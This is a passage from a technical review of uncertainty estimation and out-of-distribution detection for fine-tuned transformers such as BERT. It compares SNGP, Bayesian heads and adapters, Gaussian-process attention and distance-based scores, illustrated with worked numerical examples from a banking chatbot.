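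This shared matrix is a lower bound on the covariance for each class, not an upper bound as they describe it. Suppose a message has class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights p(1 − p) are then 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. The highest probability gives the largest weight, as it does for any set of class probabilities. A larger weight means more precision and less variance, so the shared matrix makes the model somewhat more certain than separate matrices would.

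The TensorFlow tutorial warns that the Laplace approximation makes SNGP's uncertainty differ from that of an exact Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues note that the approximation becomes exact as the amount of data grows. Both claims are correct, because the second is about the model with a fixed number of random features, not the original Gaussian process.

### From variance to probability

For a new message, the variance of the logits is φ(h)ᵀΣφ(h). A single training example shows how this depends on distance. Let the example have a weight of 1, and let the kernel amplitude be 1 and the ridge 0.1. In the usual Gaussian-process formula, where the variance before training is 1, the variance at distance d is:

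1 − exp(−d²) / (1 + 0.1)

The training example removes most of the uncertainty at its own position and almost none at a distance of 3, as the table below shows.

SNGP can turn the mean and variance into a probability in two ways. One is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws logits from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results. Only the sampling and softmax are repeated, so the message passes through BERT once. Liu and colleagues used ten draws in the 2020 paper.

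The other is the mean-field approximation, which needs no random draws:

p = softmax(logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance))

The factor π/8 is a common choice, and the TensorFlow tutorial gives 3/π² as an alternative. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the mean-field formula performed similarly, and they used the formula for the journal version's results.

With two classes, a single logit is enough, and softmax becomes 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). Suppose the logit at the training example is 4, which gives a probability of 98.2% without any correction. The table compares a mean logit that stays at 4 everywhere with one that falls in proportion to the kernel.

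| Distance | Variance | Probability if the mean stays at 4 | Mean if it follows the kernel | Probability with that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 98.1% | 4.00 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 97.2% | 2.43 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 96.7% | 0.04 | 50.9% |

With a mean of 4, a variance of 1 lowers the probability only from 98.2% to 96.7%, and lowering it to 60% would require a variance of about 245. Nearly all of the fall to 50.9% comes from the lower mean, which would give 51.1% without the variance correction.

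Each mean logit in a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, so it falls towards zero far from the data, as in the distance-based classifier that Hein and colleagues analysed. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the hidden layers preserve distances, the mean-field probabilities approach the uniform prediction as an input moves infinitely far from the data. SNGP only approximates this behaviour, because the similarities it computes from random features never settle exactly at zero. For BERT in 2020, Liu and colleagues set the explicit penalty on the output weights to zero, although the optimiser's weight decay still pulled weights towards zero. The mean and variance therefore did not come from quite the same prior.

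Increasing the scale of the variance can increase its effect. In SNGP's own formula, a ridge of 0.1 gives a variance of 10 before training, so the three variances in the table become 0.91, 6.7 and 10. A logit of 4 with a variance of 10 gives a probability of 85.8%. With a ridge of 0.001, the maximum variance is 1,000, and the same logit gives 55% at that maximum. The maximum is σ²/s, so raising the kernel amplitude also increases it.

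The size of the variance is therefore not meaningful by itself. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude by minimising the log loss on held-out messages from the same source as the training data. They don't use the training messages because a large network can overfit them, which would make its errors look too small. This tuning uses no OOD examples, so it fits the correction to mistakes on familiar messages and does not directly check how much confidence should drop for unfamiliar ones.

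They also report that the amplitude usually has little effect on OOD detection, probably because changing it multiplies every uncertainty score by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. This is true when the score is the variance, but not always when it is the maximum softmax probability, which they use in their main results. For example, suppose one message has a logit of 4 and a variance of 1, and another has a logit of 3 and a variance of 0.1. After the mean-field correction, the logits are 3.39 and 2.94, so the first message gets the more confident prediction. If both variances are 20 times larger, the corrected logits are 1.34 and 2.25, and the order reverses.

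However, the correction cannot change which class the model predicts, so SNGP's accuracy depends entirely on the mean logits. With a shared covariance matrix, all classes have the same variance, so the mean-field formula divides every logit by the same number.

By default, the example model in the TensorFlow code returns only the mean logits. Applying softmax to these gives probabilities that ignore the variance, so the user has to request the covariance and apply the correction separately.

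### The settings for BERT

Liu and colleagues recommend tuning only the spectral norm bound and the kernel amplitude for a new dataset, and leaving the other settings at their defaults. The table lists the values for their BERT experiment with 150 types of request.

| Setting | Value for BERT | How they set it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm bound c | 0.95 | Tuned on validation data |
| Kernel amplitude | 0.1 | Tuned on validation data |
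| Random features | 2,048 | Default for BERT; 512 to 2,048 is usually enough |
| Length scale | 2.0 | Default |
| Ridge factor s | 0.001 | Default |
| Power iterations per step | 1 | Default |

The main text of the journal version says that every model with a GP layer uses 1,024 random features, but the appendices of both versions list 2,048 for BERT.

The SNGP paper recommends choosing the norm bound c by trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2 and keeping the smallest that does not reduce accuracy. For dense layers, a value between 0.95 and 1 was enough. Convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image or sequence, needed much looser bounds, with c set to 6 for all the image classifiers and 10 for a model that classified bacterial DNA. The paper suggests that spectral normalisation controls the norm of a convolution imprecisely, and that other parts of the network, such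 as batch normalisation and dropout, may rescale it again.

The amplitude varied even more, from 0.001 for the DNA model to 20 for a single network on CIFAR-10. These numbers are hard to convert into an exact maximum variance because "kernel amplitude" means σ² in one place in the paper and σ in another.

In BERT, SNGP applies spectral normalisation to only one matrix, the 768 × 768 matrix of the pooler. The pooler is a dense layer that takes the vector at the classification marker after the twelfth transformer layer and passes its result to the output layer. Liu and colleagues limit the spectral norm of the pooler's matrix to 0.95. They do not apply spectral normalisation to the four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices in each of the twelve transformer layers.

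This exception is easy to miss, because the authors describe SNGP in general as adding spectral normalisation to the hidden layers, and they mention the dense layers of a transformer in their advice on c. They justify the exception by saying that pre-training already makes BERT good at preserving distances, and that further constraints might harm its accuracy and calibration. The small network in the TensorFlow tutorial is closer to the general description, since its code limits every trainable hidden layer, with a bound of 0.9.

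In the 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues also applied layer normalisation to the hidden representation before computing the random features. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so two vectors that differ only in length become identical. In the earlier two-class example, it would move the typical lost-card message at (1, 0) and the medicine question at (3, 0) to the same point. Much less is lost with 768 coordinates, and Liu and colleagues later found that the step made little difference to performance. With this step, though, the GP layer measures distances between rescaled vectors rather than between the pooler's original outputs.

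The training schedules also differed. SNGP worked better with a learning rate of 0.00005 and 40 epochs, compared with 0.0001 and 150 epochs for the "original" BERT model. A difference between the two models may therefore be partly due to these settings.

### What it costs

With random features, training takes much less computation than an exact Gaussian process. Adding one example to the precision matrix takes about D² operations, so the total grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 20,000 messages and D = 1,024 features, these updates take about 21 billion operations, and inverting the matrix once at the end takes roughly another billion. An exact Gaussian process would need about 8 trillion operations for a single inversion.

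For each prediction with 2,048 features, the GP layer needs about 1.6 million multiplications for the random features, 0.3 million for the 150 mean logits and 4.2 million for the variance. BERT's twelve layers contain about 85 million weights and use each one once per token, so an input of 32 tokens, the maximum in the experiment, needs about 2.7 billion multiplications. In theory, the GP layer adds roughly 0.2% to this. Spectral normalisation should add nothing, because the weights are already within the bound when training ends.

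The measured difference was larger, at 67%. Liu and colleagues timed plain BERT at 10.42 milliseconds per sentence and SNGP at 17.36. BERT with spectral normalisation and an ordinary dense head also took 17.36 milliseconds, although it computes no variance. The extra time therefore probably came from the software rather than the method's arithmetic, and a better implementation might remove much of it. SNGP was still about five times faster than an ensemble of ten BERT models, which took 84.46 milliseconds.

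## The case for uncertainty over the weights

SNGP uses a single set of hidden-layer weights and attaches a variance to the logits. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles instead compare the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the training data. On the Bayesian view, the uncertainty that matters is how much these predictions differ for a new message.

Suppose the two-class bot's training messages lie exactly at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second coordinate is always zero, so the messages don't constrain its weight. One head could compute the log-odds of "lost card" as 2h₁ + 0.5h₂ and another as 2h₁ − 0.5h₂, and they would agree on every training message. But for the message at (1, 20), the first head gives "lost card" a probability of almost 1 and the second gives it 0.0003. Their average is 0.5, whereas the single dense head was 88.1% confident. The medicine question at (3, 0) still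 gets an average of 0.998, because both heads give it log-odds of 6.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) extends this average to all settings of the weights w:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The posterior p(w | D), where D is the training data, gives more probability to weight settings that predict the training labels well and are plausible under the prior. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the disagreement between weight settings disappears. Gillis and Trappenberg call this the most principled framework for quantifying uncertainty.

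Averaging also helps distinguish ambiguous messages from unfamiliar ones, which a single prediction cannot do. The usual measure is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every head gives the ambiguous message "It still hasn't arrived" a probability of 0.5, both entropies are 0.69 and the difference is zero. For the unfamiliar message at (1, 20), the averaged prediction also has an entropy of 0.69, but each head is nearly certain, so the difference is close to 0.69.

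Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network as large as BERT, so practical methods approximate it. They differ mainly in which weights they vary.

### Varying the weights of a fine-tuned transformer

A variational Bayesian head replaces each weight of the dense head with a mean m and a standard deviation s. With 150 request types, BERT's dense head has 115,200 weights, so the variational head has 230,400 trainable numbers. At each training step, the variational head draws every weight as m + sε, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution, which lets gradient descent adjust both m and s.

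The training loss has two parts. One is the usual log loss, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior. For one weight with a standard normal prior, this penalty is:

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

With m = 0, the penalty is zero at s = 1 and 1.81 at s = 0.1. Training therefore favours a small s only if noise in that weight would cause mistakes on the training messages. Weights that the training messages do not constrain stay close to the prior. To make a prediction, the head draws several sets of weights, applies softmax to each set of logits and averages the results. Only the head is random, so the message passes through the transformer only once.

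Sharing one random draw across all the messages in a batch makes training noisy, but drawing a separate matrix for each message is slow. Flipout draws one matrix of deviations, ΔW, and gives each message two vectors of random signs, q for the inputs and r for the outputs. The random part of that message's logits is r ∘ (ΔW(q ∘ h)), where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The deviations are normally distributed and symmetric around zero, so flipping their signs gives another valid draw. Much of the noise then cancels when the training step averages over the batch.

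The usual variational approximation treats all weights as independent, although they are not independent in the true posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg cite studies that used Markov chain sampling as a reference and found that approximations requiring far less computation often differ from it substantially.

Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters. Fine-tuning usually includes dropout, which sets a random subset of a layer's values to zero at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on during prediction and averages the outputs of several passes. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, describe it as approximate variational inference in which the random masks define the distribution over weights. They average ten samples for each method that needs sampling, so dropout takes ten passes through the model. The user chooses the dropout rate in advance, so the amount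 of noise doesn't automatically shrink as the data grow.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random seeds. Each network can reach a different solution, with its own hidden representation. But the fine-tuned transformers in an ensemble usually start from the same pre-trained weights and differ only in the initial values of the new head, the order of the training data and the dropout masks. They may therefore disagree less than networks trained from scratch, so results from image ensembles may not apply to BERT.

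### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

The last-layer Laplace approximation leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a Gaussian to the weights of its dense head. It uses the same posterior formula as SNGP, but with the hidden representation h in place of the random cosine features. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved that this approximation is enough to limit confidence far from the data in a two-class ReLU network (*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, 2020). Hein and colleagues had earlier proved that confidence there approaches 1 without it.

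Let μ be the trained weights of the head and Σ their covariance. With the mean-field correction that SNGP also uses, the log-odds are:

z = μ·h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh)

The numerator can be no larger than ‖μ‖‖h‖. The variance hᵀΣh is at least λ_min‖h‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance in the direction that the data constrain most. As the input moves away, the numerator and denominator therefore both grow in proportion to the length of h, which cancels:

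|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)

Confidence therefore levels off below 1, but the limit can be far above 0.5. In the two-class example, suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and there are 86 training messages, all at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), each with a probability of 0.881 for its correct class. The variance of the first weight then falls to 0.1, while that of the second stays at 1.

| Message | h | Confidence with dense head | Confidence with last-layer Laplace |
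|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lost-card message | (1, 0) | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Medicine question | (3, 0) | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Message far from the axis | (1, 20) | 88.1% | 54.0% |

The method detects the message at (1, 20), but the bound in this example is 99.996%, and the medicine question remains the most confident prediction. The question lies in a direction that the training messages have constrained, so the plausible heads make similar predictions for it. An RBF kernel doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the distance between two representations rather than their direction from the origin.

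A larger prior variance would lower the limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls as the prior variance grows, but it falls on familiar inputs too. They argue that held-out familiar data are not enough to choose the variance, because those data all lie near the training set. The same criticism applies to SNGP, whose kernel amplitude Liu and colleagues choose using held-out familiar data. Kristiadi and colleagues instead favour values of the prior variance that give high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on images of random noise.

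The test of the theorem uses random noise scaled up by a factor of 100. Tuning also used random noise, so the method had already been adjusted on inputs similar to those in the test. For a network that separates two easily confused classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, average confidence on the scaled noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, and the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995. Average confidence on familiar photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%, but accuracy cannot have fallen with it because the correction does not move the decision boundary.

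The proof covers only two classes. In tests with more classes and noise scaled by 2,000, last-layer Laplace had a perfect AUROC with CIFAR-10, but with the handwritten digits of MNIST it was 99.9% confident about the noise and its AUROC was 0.096. Kristiadi and colleagues nevertheless describe all their Bayesian methods as performing well in this far-away setting. A Laplace approximation over every layer reached 0.973 on the same noise, and a Gaussian process output layer trained by variational inference reached 0.997. But with a network trained on CIFAR-100, the Gaussian process scored 0.631 in detecting house numbers, compared with 0.804 for last-layer Laplace.

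The theorem offers no guarantee for ordinary images, and the gains on them were small. Last-layer Laplace raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on scenes. It was fast, however, taking 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the plain network and 151 for the more detailed of two all-layer Laplace approximations. The theorem does not cover BERT, for the same reasons that Hein and colleagues' theorem does not, and a Bayesian head cannot repair feature collapse.

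### Bayesian adapters for large language models

Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute and memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pre-trained matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B have 65,536 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A Bayesian adapter treats some or all of these new weights as random variables.

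Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian methods should help most in fine-tuning, because the datasets are small, the resulting models are often overconfident, and the extra computation is manageable. Samplawski and colleagues' results with the Qwen3 language models partly support this. Fine-tuning on a small version of Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but also raised log loss from 1.66 to 2.61, so the fine-tuned model must have been making some of its mistakes with great confidence. But when the models had to match graphs to equations, both accuracy and log loss improved.

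Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from a trained adapter. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the adapters have about 6 million weights, so their full covariance matrix would have 36 trillion entries. The method therefore ignores correlations between layers and describes each layer by two smaller matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Some of these matrices would still be as large as the original weight matrices, so the method stores low-rank versions of those.

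To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA calculates how much each logit would change if the adapter weights changed slightly. It combines these gradients with the covariance of the adapter weights to get a Gaussian distribution over the logits, then samples from that distribution and averages the probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that sampling worked considerably better than closed-form corrections of the kind SNGP uses, possibly because the corrections ignore correlations between the logits. For SNGP, sampling and closed-form corrections performed similarly, perhaps because its shared covariance matrix treats the logits of different classes as independent.

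Later methods choose the distribution differently:

- *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and variance for every weight in A during fine-tuning, with flipout to make the sampling more efficient.
- ScalaBL, from 2025, samples only as many random numbers per adapter as its rank and uses A and B to map them to the full set of weights. This needs fewer extra parameters than BLoB.
- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to a trained adapter. A binary search finds the largest noise level that keeps performance on a set of familiar examples within a chosen tolerance.

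The evidence for these methods is mostly about calibration. Yang and colleagues report large improvements in log loss and ECE for Laplace-LoRA on six commonsense tasks and in OOD settings. Both measures require questions with a correct answer, so they can show whether confidence matches accuracy after the topic changes, but not whether the model would flag a question that fits none of its classes, as the banking bot must.

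Samplawski and colleagues also doubt that the standard tests show much benefit from Bayesian inference. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, which leaves little for a posterior over the adapter to describe. On Winogrande, all the methods tested converged to similar performance as the training set grew. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, was often competitive with BLoB and the training-free method in this kind of test. Because it uses the same constant for every question, it gives no information about which questions are unfamiliar, so a test on which it does well is a poor test of OOD detection.

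These methods also treat the billions of pre-trained weights as known. In BLoB and the training-free method, the weights can vary only in the few directions that B allows. Samplawski and colleagues' experiments allowed at most eight for each matrix. If the pre-trained layers discard the difference between two questions, every sampled adapter starts without that information.

### Gaussian processes inside attention

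Another approach places the uncertainty in the outputs of the attention layers. In ordinary attention, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares a token's query with all the keys and adds up the values, weighted by similarity. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, noticed that the mean of a sparse Gaussian process has almost the same form:

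mean(q) = Σⱼ k(q, kⱼ) vⱼ

A sparse Gaussian process summarises its training data with a small number of representative points. If a symmetric kernel replaces the softmax weights, the keys can serve as these points, and the usual formulas give a variance for the attention output.

In self-attention, the keys change with every sentence, so a direct implementation would need a new matrix inversion for each sentence and attention head, taking time that grows with the cube of the sentence length. Chen and Li avoid this by learning a separate set of global keys, which all sentences share, and calculating the variance from these alone. When a query is far from every global key, the variance returns to its prior level. The model then samples an output and passes it to the next layer, so uncertainty can build up through the network.

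Distance therefore affects the uncertainty inside every attention layer, not only after the last one as in SNGP. Chen and Li report better calibration and OOD detection on text, images and graphs, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary transformers. But the method is hard to add to a pre-trained model, because a symmetric kernel requires queries and keys to share one projection matrix, and BERT has learned a separate matrix for each.

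### Confident members and single representations

Liu and colleagues object that if all the members of an ensemble make confident predictions far from the data, their average will be confident too, as happened with the medicine question at the start of this section. On the two-moons data, both the ensemble and a network with Monte Carlo dropout made confident predictions far from the data.

Bayesians reply that SNGP has only one hidden representation. If it maps the medicine question into the middle of the lost-card cluster, its variance there will be low. A second network, trained from another seed, might place the question outside that cluster and give a different answer. Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from such disagreement between separate solutions, and that only ensembles of whole networks provide it. But they also rate some distance-aware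 single networks, including DUQ, among the best at OOD detection.

SNGP is itself Bayesian in its last layer, where it has a Gaussian posterior over the output weights, so Gillis and Trappenberg classify it with last-layer Laplace. The two sides therefore disagree about which weights should be random and which features those weights should act on.

| Method | What is random at prediction | Hidden representation |
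|---|---|---|
| Variational head, last-layer Laplace | Weights of the dense head | One, used directly |
| SNGP | Output weights | One, converted to random cosine features |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout masks | Changes with each pass |
| Deep ensemble | Nothing, but each member has its own weights | One per member |
| BLoB | Adapter matrix A | Changes with each sample |
| Sparse Gaussian-process attention | Attention outputs | Changes with each sample |

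The approaches can also be combined. Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, put random weights, a sparse Gaussian process and spectral normalisation in one method, though their classification and segmentation tests use only image networks. Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGP models wherever resources permit. Each member should become less confident with distance, and the differences between members should reveal uncertainty about the representation itself. Their results for image networks trained on CIFAR-100 show what each part contributes:

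| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers (far OOD) | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (near OOD) | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4% | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.258 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 82.5% | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.146 |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 82.5% | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.064 |

SNGP helped most with the far-OOD images and calibration, while ensembling helped most with accuracy and the near-OOD images. The combination was close to the best single result in every column. Liu and colleagues write that ensembling SNGP improves all metrics, but two of the combination's figures are worse than those of a single SNGP model. The differences are small, and the far-OOD score varied by about 0.02 between training runs.

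Adding dropout or ensembling to SNGP sometimes made calibration clearly worse. Adding Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 raised the ECE on clean images from 0.030 to 0.128, and ensembling SNGP on ImageNet raised the ECE from 0.013 to 0.039. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence, which helps overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident. An SNGP ensemble also loses the method's main practical advantage, which is needing only one forward pass, because each member needs its own.

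## The case for a plain head on pre-trained features

The least computationally demanding of the three remedies leaves the model as it is and relies on pre-training to keep unfamiliar messages apart from familiar ones. After training, a developer can score how unfamiliar each message is with one pass through the model and no retraining. Computing the score requires access to the model's logits or hidden vectors, which a company that rents a model through an online interface may not have.

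### Scores from the logits

Besides the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k, a developer can compute an energy score from the same logits:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar message. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but energy also depends on their overall size. For example, logits of (5, 4) and (1, 0) both give the first class a probability of 0.731, but their energies are −5.31 and −1.31, so a message with the second pair of logits counts as less familiar.

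This helps only if familiar messages tend to have larger logits. In the two-class bot, the typical lost-card message has an energy of −1.13 and the medicine question has an energy of −3.00, so both scores rank the medicine question as more familiar.

### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis distance bypasses the head and works on the hidden representation h. The developer runs the training messages through the model and computes the mean vector μ_c of each class. A covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how the vectors spread around their means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

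M(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose the lost-card training messages are at (0.8, 0), (1.2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the balance messages are at their mirror images across the vertical axis. The class means are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The variance around them is 0.02 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, so Σ⁻¹ multiplies the squared deviations by 50 and 2. A message at (1.5, 0) scores 0.5² × 50 = 12.5. A message at (1, 2) is four times as far from the lost-card mean in a straight line but scores 2² × 2 = 8, because the training messages vary more in that direction.

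The plain distance often misses near-OOD inputs, according to Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the classes:

R(h) = M(h) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

In the example, the overall mean μ₀ is (0, 0), and the overall variances are 1.02 and 0.5.

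| Message | h | Distance to nearest class | Distance to all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lost-card message | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Vaguely worded card query | (0.5, 0) | 12.5 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Medicine question | (3, 0) | 200 | 8.8 | 191.2 |
| Message far from the axis | (1, 20) | 800 | 801.0 | −1.0 |

Both distances flag the medicine question, which both logit scores missed. But the relative distance gives the message at (1, 20) the same score as a typical lost-card message. The second coordinate does not help to tell the classes apart, so its contributions cancel in the relative distance.

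Ren and colleagues want this cancellation because such coordinates can obscure the useful ones. If the features follow a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the squared distance of familiar messages from their class mean averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. Suppose unfamiliar messages are shifted by three standard deviations in one direction and otherwise look familiar. The shift adds only 9 to their average squared distance. With a single class, the AUROC would be about 0.56, compared with 0.97 for a score that used only the informative direction.

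Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The two sets of images differed in the 120 directions where the features varied most but looked alike in the rest. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. It rescales every vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new message to its k-th nearest training message:

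N(h) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

Here, u is the rescaled vector of the new message and u₍ₖ₎ is that of the neighbour. Rescaling discards length, so with k = 1 the medicine question at (3, 0) coincides with the training message at (1.2, 0) and scores zero. The message at (1, 20) scores 0.72. Losing the length should matter less with 768 coordinates, where two messages rarely point in the same direction. The method also has to store every training vector, which takes 11.5 million numbers for 15,000 messages, compared with about 0.7 million for the Mahalanobis distance with 150 classes.

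### The studies that built the case

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers to label short film reviews as positive or negative. They used the maximum softmax probability to detect texts from five other sources, including newsgroup posts and picture captions. The average AUROC was 0.881 to 0.887 for BERT and RoBERTa, but 0.493 to 0.725 for older models based on word counts or word vectors. The word-count model's AUROC on newsgroup posts was 0.17, which means it usually gave the posts a higher maximum probability than the film reviews.

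The detectors still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD texts, the smaller BERT model also flagged 33% of the film reviews, and RoBERTa flagged 43%. The five OOD sources were also far from film reviews, so the test gives little evidence about near-OOD detection.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not fully explain why pre-trained transformers are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They suggest that the variety of the pre-training text and the task of predicting missing words may both contribute. Higher accuracy alone does not explain the advantage, since more accurate models are not always better at detection. Nor does the amount of pre-training text, since GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT.

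Pre-training had helped less in an earlier test on images, reported in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). For a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, pre-training raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 0.718 to 0.739, but AUROC fell on four of the eight OOD datasets.

The next step was to replace softmax confidence with a distance. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets of requests to digital assistants and averaged the results of ten runs in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. On CLINC150, which has 150 supported request types, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for softmax confidence. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unsupported requests, the false-alarm rate fell from 11.6% to 6.8%. The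 distance also did better on the other two datasets.

A word-count model had already reached 0.915 on CLINC150, so many of the dataset's unsupported requests are recognisable from vocabulary alone. The remaining errors involve harder requests, such as one to read out a friend's text message, which the fine-tuned model accepted because it resembled the supported request to send one. Some apparent errors came from wrong labels. For example, a question about today's weather was marked as unsupported even though the dataset has a weather category.

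Podolskiy and colleagues also examined why the distance worked. After fine-tuning, the 150 class means were nearly at right angles to one another, and most messages lay close to their own mean. Familiar messages therefore varied mainly in about 150 directions. Unsupported requests stood out in the other directions, where the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations because familiar messages hardly vary. Ren and colleagues found the opposite in their image network, so the most informative directions depend on the model and the data.

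In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then tested how well it detected near-OOD images from CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.962 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.921 with softmax confidence, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. One of the researchers also tried the task, using a simple program to sort the images, and scored about 0.96.

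The architecture was only part of the explanation. A network without attention, pre-trained on the same images, reached 0.953, while two convolutional networks reached 0.817 and 0.901. Pre-training with labels also helped. A transformer pre-trained without labels scored 0.888, compared with 0.931 for one that used them and had similar accuracy after fine-tuning.

Those labels make the result harder to interpret. ImageNet-21k, the pre-training set, has about 21,000 categories, which almost certainly include the cats, ships and lorries of CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned classifier had not seen the test images, but the transformer had already learned to distinguish the kinds of object they showed. A bank's chatbot may have a similar advantage with medical questions, which are common in ordinary text, but not with questions about a product launched after pre-training.

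Fort and colleagues also gave the detector examples of the unfamiliar classes. They trained a small classifier on the transformer's features, using one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 class, and the AUROC rose to 0.987. A bank that saves the unsupported requests it receives could do the same, but the result applies to classes the detector has seen, so it doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new kind of request.

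### How fine-tuning changes the separation

Detection may not need fine-tuning if pre-trained features already separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this by computing distances from RoBERTa's features before any fine-tuning. Their familiar data were mostly newsgroup posts, and the OOD texts came from seven other datasets. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar posts, a detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted no OOD texts from six of the datasets and 1.2% from the seventh. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, it accepted between 9% and 29%.

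The result reversed when the familiar and OOD texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split the categories of a news dataset into a familiar group and an OOD group. Before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. Ren and colleagues made similar comparisons with BERT on CLINC150 and on bacterial DNA, where the OOD classes were bacteria discovered later.

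| Familiar data and OOD data | Score | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; sentence pairs from a reasoning test | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Long film reviews; short film reviews | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News categories; other news categories | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.877 |
| News categories; other news categories | Nearest neighbour | 0.816 | 0.925 |
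| Supported requests; unsupported requests | Mahalanobis | 0.755 | 0.979 |
| Supported requests; unsupported requests | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.920 | 0.976 |
| Known bacteria; later discoveries | Mahalanobis | 0.485 | 0.559 |
| Known bacteria; later discoveries | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.604 | 0.720 |

The first four rows come from Uppaal and colleagues and the rest from Ren and colleagues. One of the news results may contain a copying error, because Uppaal and colleagues list identical figures for two training losses. A third loss gave almost the same result, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether that news result is correct.

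Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the features are arranged. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, where the means of different classes are only 1.5 degrees apart on average. A text from another source falls outside the cluster and is easy to detect. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the average angle is 91 degrees, and some unfamiliar texts fall in the space between the classes. In the news test, by contrast, the unfamiliar categories start inside the same cluster as the familiar ones, and fine-tuning separates the two.

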